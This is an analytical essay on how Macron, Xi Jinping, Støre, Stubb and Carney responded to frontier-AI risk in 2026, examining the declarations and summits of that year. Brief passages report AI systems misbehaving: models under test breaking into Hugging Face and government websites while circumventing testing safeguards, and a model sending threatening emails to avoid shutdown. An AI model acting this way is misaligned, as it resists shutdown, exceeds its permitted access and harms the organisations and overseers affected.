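On 9 November Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six countries to sign: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which does not list Sakana AI.

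At least eight of the original ten companies had been at the Évian lunch. Google and Meta had also sent people to Évian, but neither signed. China and the United States did not sign either, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

| Subject | What the text promises | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, with non-sensitive results made public in a standard format | No deadline |
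| Outside evaluators | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will have mechanisms to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Incidents | Signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
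| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for reporting systemic risks | No law or body named |

CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, objected that the text is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc pointed out that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a company can run every test, publish the results and release the model whatever they show. CeSIA had particular reason to be disappointed, since in 2025 it had helped organise an appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

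The objection seems right about the text as a whole, but one sentence goes further. In it, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How demanding this is depends on each country's standards, and it means very little where there are none. In Europe the standards come largely from the AI law that Macron criticised in 2023, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Macron was now asking American companies to promise voluntarily much of what he had not wanted the EU to impose on Mistral.

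The text is also lenient toward open models. It acknowledges the risk that users will remove safeguards, but says in the same sentence that the benefits of models with downloadable weights must be preserved. The shutdown promise covers only what a developer controls, which excludes copies that others have already downloaded. Mistral and Hugging Face could sign the text without changing how they work.

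### What moved him

Macron's own explanation is that AI had become visibly riskier. In his post announcing the Paris Call, he wrote that AI was advancing very fast and that people had already seen it bring real risks to collective security ("on l'a déjà vu"). The remark is short and public, but it is consistent with Barrot's account and the order of events. In February 2025 the case for alarm rested mainly on forecasts and laboratory tests, but by the autumn of 2026 a model had broken into a company with French roots.

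The Paris Call names "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", and asks for warnings when such incidents happen. Fear of losing access to American AI does not explain this well, because a country that merely wanted to keep buying it would gain little by drawing attention to models that escape their developers' control. Most of Macron's safety diplomacy also came after the United States lifted its controls on 30 June. But the United States could cut off its allies again, so the fear may have persisted. Many people also worked on the wording, so the phrase about loss of control may owe more to the researchers and companies involved than to Macron.

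Macron's concern about access to American models explains his tone in June, his promise of money for French AI and his proposal for a shared model. That concern and his worry about the models' danger also reinforced each other, because US controls had shown him that Washington considered the models dangerous enough to withhold. This gave him a reason both to take the danger seriously and to want a model of his own.

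Macron's concern for children came earlier and led to separate policies. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, before either Mythos or the controls, he promised to make protecting children from AI and digital abuse a priority of France's year chairing the G7. In September, France, Spain, Kenya and Australia presented a plan on children and AI with the support of 26 states, according to Élysée's *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026), a release from the president's office. A charter on safer AI for children, Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), followed the day after the Paris Call. The Paris Call does not mention children. Macron may care about them a great deal, but that concern does not explain promises about frontier models.

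Macron's term ends in May 2027 and the constitution bars him from a third consecutive one, so he has strong reason to want a lasting achievement. That helps to explain why he packed so many events into the autumn. It explains less well why they focused on safety, because he already wanted a legacy in February 2025 and pursued it through data centres. If safety had become the better legacy by 2026, the incidents of that summer are again the most likely reason.

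A fairly limited change of belief probably contributed to Macron's new position. He seems to have gone from regarding catastrophic risk as a distraction to regarding powerful models as a present threat to security, but nothing he said in these months shows that he came to fear extinction. The change also doesn't look especially personal, since Canada, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands also depend on American models, saw the same incidents and signed the same text. Trump saw the incidents too and called the alarm a conspiracy, but he had an American lead in AI to defend.

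Macron's record gives little evidence of whether he would put AI safety ahead of French industry, because he has not yet had to choose between them. His call for tests caused him no trouble with Mistral, which signed. He would face a harder choice if a French model failed an outside evaluation and its developer still wanted to release it.

Macron's commitment to technological independence goes back much further, and he has backed it with money and political effort since 2018. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after the Paris Call, he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML. The aim was to help European technology grow in the face of faster global competition, according to Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026). The same day, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private programme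 for "sovereign" European AI research, and Macron's office published a second Paris call, for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness.

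## Xi Jinping's statements on AI risk: what official texts can show

Anyone who wants to know what Xi Jinping thinks about AI has to work from official texts. Xi, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, gives no candid interviews, and his aides do not publish memoirs. Macron, by contrast, talks to reporters constantly, and France's foreign minister has explained in print why the country acted. Officials draft Xi's speeches collectively, so a sentence about the dangers of AI may have come from Xi, a ministry or a committee.

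Xi's official statements on AI risk are better evidence of what the Chinese leadership has agreed to say than of what Xi himself fears. They still show something about him, because nobody can make him say something he objects to.

### How specialists read the texts

Readers of party documents pay attention to who delivers a message. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the idea at an Asia-Pacific summit later that year, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at the 2026 conference (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). When the general secretary takes over a subject from the premier, officials learn that the party now gives it more weight.

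Official texts also differ in authority. A decision of the party's Central Committee guides every ministry and province, while a speech to foreign guests need not change anything at home. The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, holds study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi comments. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of short analyses from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that Xi uses these sessions to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Outsiders see only a summary from Xinhua, the state news agency.

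Because the drafters reuse approved wording, a new phrase is probably deliberate. In 2018, leaders called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and Xi repeated the phrase in 2025, so his use of it revealed little about any new concern. A missing phrase can also be informative, but it is harder to interpret because a summary may omit it to save space.

Xi's wording also varies with his audience. He presents AI to foreigners as a shared human problem and a matter of fairness between rich and poor countries. At a domestic conference on cities in July 2025, he complained that local officials always proposed the same few projects, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should really be developing them. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, treats the question as a sign that party leaders saw dangers in an unchecked rush into AI, though the danger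 Xi described was wasted money.

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and DigiChina's editor notes that no English choice is perfect. An English reader who sees "AI safety" may think of machines escaping control when the drafters had hackers or banned political content in mind.

### From the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai speech

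Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative called for developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, so that phrase was nearly three years old when it drew attention in 2026. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, a complaint aimed at American limits on chip exports.

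The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 is the highest-ranking of the main texts and the least detailed. It was mostly a plan for economic reform. Its line on AI safety promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" but did not specify which risks those systems would cover.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, seven years after the first. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, told DigiChina that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. The summary of the session included a whole paragraph on safety instead of the usual sentence or two. Xi asked for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, but he didn't name a specific technology or describe a scenario.

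Helen Toner of Georgetown University was more struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention language models, AI agents or superintelligence, and the invited lecturer was an older machine-learning researcher who specialised in computer vision. Someone preoccupied with losing control of frontier AI would probably have invited a different expert. But the session may have covered more than Xinhua reported. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that frontier risks were on the agenda.

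Xi gave his fullest public statement on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had never before attended the conference in person, although it began in 2018. His address, published in English as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), covered openness and growth, security, respect for different civilisations, and global governance, in that order. Under security, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, another reference to export controls.

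Near the end, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called this his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She also noted that he distinguished "inherent" risks, which come from the model itself, from "secondary" risks, which come from its effects. The distinction could mean that he worries about flaws in how models are built as well as about people misusing them.

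*Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), the short report that the state news agency Xinhua published that day, omits the warning about loss of control. The report covers only the four numbered points, and the warning comes in the closing remarks, so editors may simply have cut the ending rather than deliberately toned down the message.

### The case that Xi is worried

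*Is Xi an AI doomer?* (The Economist, August 2024) connected several signs of concern about AI among China's leaders. It opens with a visit to Beijing in July 2023, when Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state who had helped restore relations with China in the 1970s, warned Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI. American technology executives and former officials then held a series of informal talks with Chinese counterparts, the Kissinger Dialogues, partly about how to protect the world from those risks.

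Kissinger could have influenced Xi's initiative, which Xi announced three months after their meeting. However, nobody has published Xi's reply or traced an instruction from the meeting to the drafters. Chinese officials could also read the public warnings that Sunak had taken up that spring. The visit shows that Xi had heard the argument for catastrophic risk from a man he respected. Xi therefore passes what Van Evera calls a hoop test of whether he was worried, but many leaders who were not worried would pass it too.

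Some Chinese scientists with standing in Beijing make the same argument. The most prominent is Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua University's AI college and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Xi praised his work in a letter in June 2024. A year later, Fu reports, Yao spoke of "existential risks" from large language models and cited a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. Zeng Yi, who directs a research centre on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, fears that AI will surpass human intelligence.

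The Economist described China's elite as split over AI, and Fu's survey of the debate supports this. One group of advisers expects AI to advance every industry and partly make up for an ageing population. The sceptics Fu describes mostly worry about duplicated investment, exaggerated claims, lost jobs and disappointing growth, and only a few talk about extinction. If Xi is listening to the sceptics, he may mainly be hearing that AI is a poor investment.

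The best evidence from Xi's own words is probably what he said at a Politburo session in January 2026. According to Arcesati, he warned about losing control of future technologies in general, six months before he applied the warning to AI in Shanghai. If he had adopted the phrase only to impress foreigners, he would have had less reason to use it first with senior party officials. But the party publishes summaries of these sessions and knows that foreigners read them.

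Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group also noticed a change in emphasis. She wrote that in earlier speeches by Chinese leaders, safety tended to come last or receive "a dutiful nod". In July 2026 Xi gave it more space, both in Shanghai and at a national science conference a few days earlier. Together, the two changes make it harder to dismiss the Shanghai warning as an unconsidered slogan, though neither proves that Xi is afraid.

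### Growth, censorship and diplomacy

Xi says at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. In Shanghai he called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and described the present as a rare, historic opportunity. At the April 2025 session he told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Triolo read this as a response to the fear of falling behind, and summed up the Politburo's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy".

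*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that control and growth have competed in Chinese policy since 2017, and that the balance shifts with how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. Lu's explanation of the Shanghai speech fits this pattern. She wrote that officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to say more about it as those models approached the frontier.

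That pattern is consistent with sincere worry. A government has more reason to fear its own models as they become more capable, so real concern would rise along with confidence. The pattern mainly counts against the idea that Kissinger gave Xi a fixed belief in 2023, because such a belief should have produced stronger language well before 2025.

A second explanation is that "safe" and "controllable" AI often means AI that respects the party's control of information. Wagner and Zhou observed in 2025 that Chinese regulations focused mainly on political content, privacy and bias, although technical standards bodies were starting to discuss existential threats. Fu cites a warning from the Ministry of State Security that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion. A former dean at Peking University pointed out that only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model datasets is Chinese. Officials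 who have spent decades filtering the internet see models trained on foreign writing as a threat, even if those models do exactly what their users ask.

An essay in the party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the Shanghai speech, also broadens the idea of human control. Arcesati reads it as being about preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Western researchers who discuss loss of control usually mean a superintelligent system that its makers cannot stop, so Xi may be using their terms to express a different fear.

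Xi's third reason to speak was diplomatic. He announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI that month, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Xi's offers therefore suited the governments he was trying to recruit for his new organisation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued that the organisation could attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to live under rules they did not help write.

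An official who wanted only to extend China's influence would have recommended most of that speech. The warning about loss of control is harder to explain this way, because it offers little to a government looking for training places and cheap models. Lu suggested that it might instead have been meant for the scientists and former heads of state who had called for international limits on AI, but left open whether the new emphasis was strategic or opportunistic.

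### What China has given up

The Chinese government has accepted real sacrifices to make AI "controllable", but mostly in senses that have little to do with machines escaping human control.

| What "controllable" can mean | What China has done | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not spread banned political content | Made companies pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public | Months of delay for early chatbots |
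| China does not depend on foreign technology | Built its own chips and bought few of the American ones it could get | Probably less computing power for its AI companies |
| Hackers cannot exploit AI systems | Banned a popular AI agent in banks and other sensitive sectors | Slower use of a product people liked |
| AI systems stay under human command | Placed modest requirements on the underlying models | Apparently little |

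The content rules took effect in August 2023, and their first requirement is that generated content uphold "core socialist values". Baidu, the Chinese search company, had unveiled its chatbot that March but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, while OpenAI was gaining users around the world. The delay shows that the party will slow a promising technology when it sees a threat to its control of information.

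The evidence on chips comes from Scott Bessent, who was defending American export policy at the time. In November 2026 he said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, which would show a commitment to self-reliance rather than concern about AI risk.

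The closest thing to a safety restriction concerned OpenClaw, a program that lets AI act on a person's computer. *Technological trade-offs* describes a craze for the program in China, which soon had more users than America. Some users lost data, and others' agents ran up large computing bills. The authorities worried that hackers could easily target the agents and that the agents could take over devices. After regulators banned the program in sensitive sectors, people began paying to have it removed. The article calls it unusual for Chinese officials to want to slow an AI application, so the case shows that they will act on some dangers. But these were ordinary cybersecurity problems, and nothing connects the decision to Xi personally.

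Lu wrote in July 2026 that China imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Arcesati mentioned media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but could not tell whether the aim was safety or to stop technology leaking abroad.

Limiting open models would help show Xi's priorities. Schaefer considers the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and Xi encouraged open source again in Shanghai. If Xi gave up that advantage because the models had become too dangerous to publish, it would be much better evidence of worry than any of his speeches. Fear of leaks would be the better explanation if he limited foreign access while Chinese companies carried on as before.

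So far, Xi has not shown that he would make sacrifices to reduce the kind of risk that Kissinger described. This is only mild evidence against his sincerity. He may think the danger is real but some years away, or that China would gain nothing by slowing down alone. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported in September that Xi and Trump had both rejected calls from American technology companies to slow development.

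It is even harder to say whether another leader would have acted differently. Xi has no known rival for his post whose views on AI we could compare with his. Some studies find that individual leaders matter more in autocracies. But party leaders were asking for controllable AI in 2018, and the premier proposed the new organisation before Xi took it up. A different general secretary would probably have used much the same language, but might not have gone to Shanghai to deliver it.

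### The 2026 meetings with Trump

By early December, Xi and Trump had met three times in 2026. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, led to an agreement to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses, which is a reason to hold them whether or not any of the participants fear AI.

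Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that before the second meeting, held in Washington on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control at the White House that day. The two positions are compatible if Xi wanted principles without new limits, but Trump's description is not a reliable guide to what Xi thinks.

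The Washington summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

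Xi's beliefs do little to explain the channel. Stan reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents at talks before the summit, and Bessent made it his priority there. Two governments that distrust each other have good reason to want such a channel, because one could mistake an accident for an attack. Trump agreed to it within two weeks of calling the alarm about AI a conspiracy, so agreeing evidently did not require much personal fear of the technology.

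The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

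Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached a more specific agreement, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He was inconsistent about its scope, referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, though it reports that Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's claim is therefore less well confirmed than Biden and Xi's narrower 2024 promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, which the Chinese summary that year included.

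The same Xinhua report gives a small reason for caution about accepting one side's account of what Xi has agreed to. After the September summit, the White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. In Xinhua's English account of the November meeting, Trump uses the new name, but Xi still refers to artificial intelligence.

The new dialogue was due to meet by November, and Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If China offered to share the results of dangerous-capability tests on its best models, it would be giving a rival information about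 their weaknesses. Xi would have to approve the offer, which would be a larger concession than any he has yet made on AI risk.

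## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI: leaders acting together

On 21 September 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, a group of mostly smaller countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started it, and twenty other leaders and ministers had signed by publication. The substitution test is easier to apply to a joint appeal than to one leader's decision, because its signatures show how many others were willing to take the same step in the same week.

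### How the call came about

On 16 September Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) ("AI warnings have made Støre phone abroad") reported that the prime minister was in close contact with colleagues in other countries about how to respond politically to the warnings from AI companies. He expected to raise the subject at the UN General Assembly the following week, but he mentioned neither Stubb nor an appeal.

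Zeff and colleagues describe what happened next, partly from Støre's account. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, asking him to join, and Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland, while Macron's government pressed the UN Security Council to take up AI. Støre and Stubb published their two pages on the Monday, and Støre later spent a day in Ottawa with Carney.

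Carney's ten-minute reply is good evidence that the leaders themselves drove the project, since he did not wait for a department to prepare advice. But he could say yes quickly because he had been thinking about the subject for months and because joining committed him to very little. Officials probably did most of the drafting and signature collecting. The story of the reply also comes from Støre, and it reflects well on him.

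### What the signatories asked for

The official text, on the website of the President of Finland, contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

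The signatories address their call for "mandatory" testing to companies, but no company can make testing compulsory for its rivals. Only governments can do that, and the signatories did not commit to passing any laws.

Press summaries made the third request sound stronger too. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reproduced an agency summary in which the new institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits, somewhat as a court would. In the English text, governments would instead meet when a model becomes capable enough to pass a threshold.

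The two founders may not have agreed about speed. Støre said that development had to go at a pace that lets people keep control. In the Finnish release, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb says that people can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation is right. In the Norwegian version that NRK quoted, his third option is to slow development down. If the Norwegian wording is accurate, Stubb presented a slowdown as an alternative to his own proposal on the same day that Støre asked for a controlled pace. The difference may come only from translation, but it is a reason not to assume that Stubb and Støre held the same beliefs because they signed the same text.

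### Who signed and who stayed out

The official list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two signatories, Stubb and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 21 countries, probably by counting Finland twice. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

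Zeff and colleagues describe "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers". That fits the organisers better than the full list of signatories, which includes two African presidents and two Gulf states. Bahrain, Turkey and the Emirates also signed in the names of their foreign ministers rather than their leaders, so their signatures are almost no evidence of what those leaders believe.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Neither did Sweden, although its four Nordic neighbours did. Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN the next day, so his absence reflects his views. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline, but Macron was pressing the same subject at the Security Council that week, so the absence does not mean that he was indifferent. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said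 that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chaired the G20, according to Stanciuc. Leaders with plans of their own had little to gain from joining somebody else's, so the French and British absences reflect those plans more than a lack of concern.

### When Støre, Stubb and Carney became concerned

Støre passes the timing test by only a few days. In the interview of 16 September, he said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of what they made. He found it "very thought-provoking" that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses, and said these warnings were why he had contacted colleagues abroad. Few leaders have named the cause of their concern so plainly, and Støre's concern was not long-held.

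A speech he gave to his party's congress that week, on 15 September, suggests the same. He talked about AI in schools and argued that children should learn to understand the technology but should not let it think for them. He did not mention losing control of AI, though a politician who had privately worried about it for months could have used the speech to say so. The omission is weak evidence, since a party congress may care more about schools.

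Stubb's statement at the launch is the earliest clear evidence that he was concerned about controlling frontier models. He called AI one of humanity's greatest technological changes and said people should be in the driver's seat. The statement cannot show whether his concern came before the project or arose with it.

Carney's interest in a body for AI standards predates the September warnings, so they cannot have given him the idea. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that at the Évian lunch in June he compared a proposed forum on AI standards to the Financial Stability Board. G20 leaders created that board after the financial crisis to coordinate the regulation of banks and markets, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. By September he was proposing a "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

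Few heads of government besides Carney have run an international regulator, so the idea reflects one leader's own thinking more clearly than anything else in the episode. But it reflects his beliefs about institutions, and someone could want a stability board for AI while thinking the technology fairly safe. The June evidence is also second-hand, because reporters heard the comparison from Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive.

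Carney changed his mind about who should lead. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed at the June lunch that the United States lead an alliance to set the rules, and Canada agreed. Three months later, Carney was helping to build a group without the United States. The leaders and aides who talked to Zeff and colleagues described the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks, which would be enough to explain the change.

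Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, may have the longest public record of concern of any signatory. In her State of the Union speech of September 2023, she quoted the experts' warning about extinction, six weeks before Sunak did. She signed the 2026 call but did not start it, which suggests that early conviction did not decide who led.

### The breach, the UN panel and the companies' warnings

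The most dramatic AI incident governments faced that summer came in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. The call's signatories wrote of systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This closely matches the break-in, though they named no company.

Also in July, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. Tanner and colleagues note that the first report of the UN's new scientific panel on AI informed the talks. According to the Finnish release, the secretary-general called uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

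Most of the warnings came from the companies and their employees. Constantin reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about the US government's exact role. At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) covered a letter calling for international coordination to build tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

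In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that he thought it more than 10% likely that AI would kill everyone within a decade. By then more than a thousand AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development, and Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all voiced concern publicly. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported on 15 September that the leading companies had been privately discussing a new safety body.

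The executives' September warnings explain the date of the call better than the July break-in does. The call came less than two weeks after the warnings but more than two months after the break-in, and Støre gave the warnings as his reason. The break-in may still have mattered indirectly, by frightening the executives who gave the warnings.

The leaders' lack of expertise made them likely to react together. The G7 Research Group wrote before Évian that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that all had minimal knowledge of the latest developments. Leaders who cannot judge the danger themselves depend on the small number of researchers and executives who can. When those people raise the alarm, every leader hears it within the same week.

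Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on global rules might become possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction had become too serious to ignore. This prediction carries more weight than an explanation written afterwards because it was made six months before the call. It was only partly correct, though, since a request to "explore" an institution is not rapid progress.

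### Twenty-two signatures as evidence

The 22 signatures are closer to one sign that events were driving the leaders than to 22 separate signs. People who receive the same invitation answer it at about the same time, so the signatures would fall on the same day even if each leader had become worried in a different year.

Leaders who moved separately are better evidence. Støre was phoning colleagues by 16 September. Euronews published *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) the same day. Its headline echoed Amodei's plan to pace development, which had been published days before. France was arranging the Security Council meeting of 23 September. If these three moves were unconnected, and each could have come at any time in the roughly 150 weeks (75 fortnights) since the Bletchley summit, the chance that the other two would fall in the same fortnight as Støre's would be 1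 in 75 × 75, or about 1 in 5,600.

The UN's calendar makes the coincidence much less surprising. Leaders save initiatives for the General Assembly, which opens every September, and there had been three Septembers since Bletchley. If each of the three leaders had picked one of those Septembers at random, the chance of all three picking the same one would be 1 in 9. The calendar cannot explain why they acted in 2026 rather than in 2024 or 2025, when they held the same offices and went to the same meetings, but the incidents and warnings can.

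Some joint appeal or conference on frontier AI would probably have happened that autumn even if Støre had never sent his message, because France, Britain and Canada were all preparing something. His belief seems unlikely to have been necessary for diplomacy of this general kind, but it is more likely to have been necessary for this particular text.

### Why Norway and Finland led

The events cannot explain why these two countries went first. The leaders of Ireland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Singapore read the same warnings but waited to be asked, even though their countries are also small, rich and dependent on other countries' models.

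Norway's interests explain why it wanted the call. When NRK asked what an appeal could change, Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister, answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research. That reasoning applies to nearly every country on the list, so it better explains signing the call than leading it.

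Støre's conviction may explain the difference, and his comparison with arms companies sounds like something he had thought through himself. His career may also explain it. As foreign minister he had started the negotiations that led to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which the United States never joined. He therefore knew how to assemble a coalition of willing countries without the biggest military power, and may have used the same approach again for AI. Both explanations depend on Støre himself, but if his experience mattered more than his conviction, another prime minister with the same fear of AI and no such experience might not have taken part.

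The leaders also changed what the companies had asked for. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman wanted an American-led body, while the signatories referred to UN members and to not widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. National interest explains this change at least as well as the leaders' beliefs do, since countries without frontier companies gain from shared expertise and from a body in which they have a vote.

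### What signing cost

The call is weak evidence of conviction because the leaders who signed it gave up little by doing so. None of the companies whose chiefs were raising the alarm is based in a signatory country. Canada has Cohere and Germany has Black Forest Labs, but both are much smaller than the leading American companies, and most of the burden of compulsory testing would fall on firms in the United States and China. Eight of the twenty countries belong to the European Union, whose AI law already requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models.

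Signing carried some diplomatic risk. Norway, Finland, Estonia and Latvia border Russia and rely on the American alliance, and Canada sells most of its exports to the United States. Trump was calling the alarm about AI a conspiracy that same month. But the text does not mention him or the United States, and it praises AI's potential before discussing its dangers, so it contained little to resent. Støre took a slightly greater risk by criticising Trump's priorities to the Wall Street Journal.

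The signatories could have made a more demanding commitment, such as promising to keep models that had not passed an outside test out of their own ministries and hospitals. That would have deprived them of useful products, but it would have put real commercial pressure on developers without requiring agreement from Washington or Beijing. The call contains no such promise. The leaders may still have been sincere, since a short appeal written in days may have been all they could agree on.

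### What had followed by December

*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September, days after the call, at which Trump and AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment. The signatories of the call had asked for outside evaluators, but this commitment left audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority would receive the reports or punish failures. Three days before the lunch, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had entered websites of the Commerce Department and the American financial regulator mid-year. The confirmation came too late to influence the call, but the signatories wanted governments to report incidents of this kind to one another.

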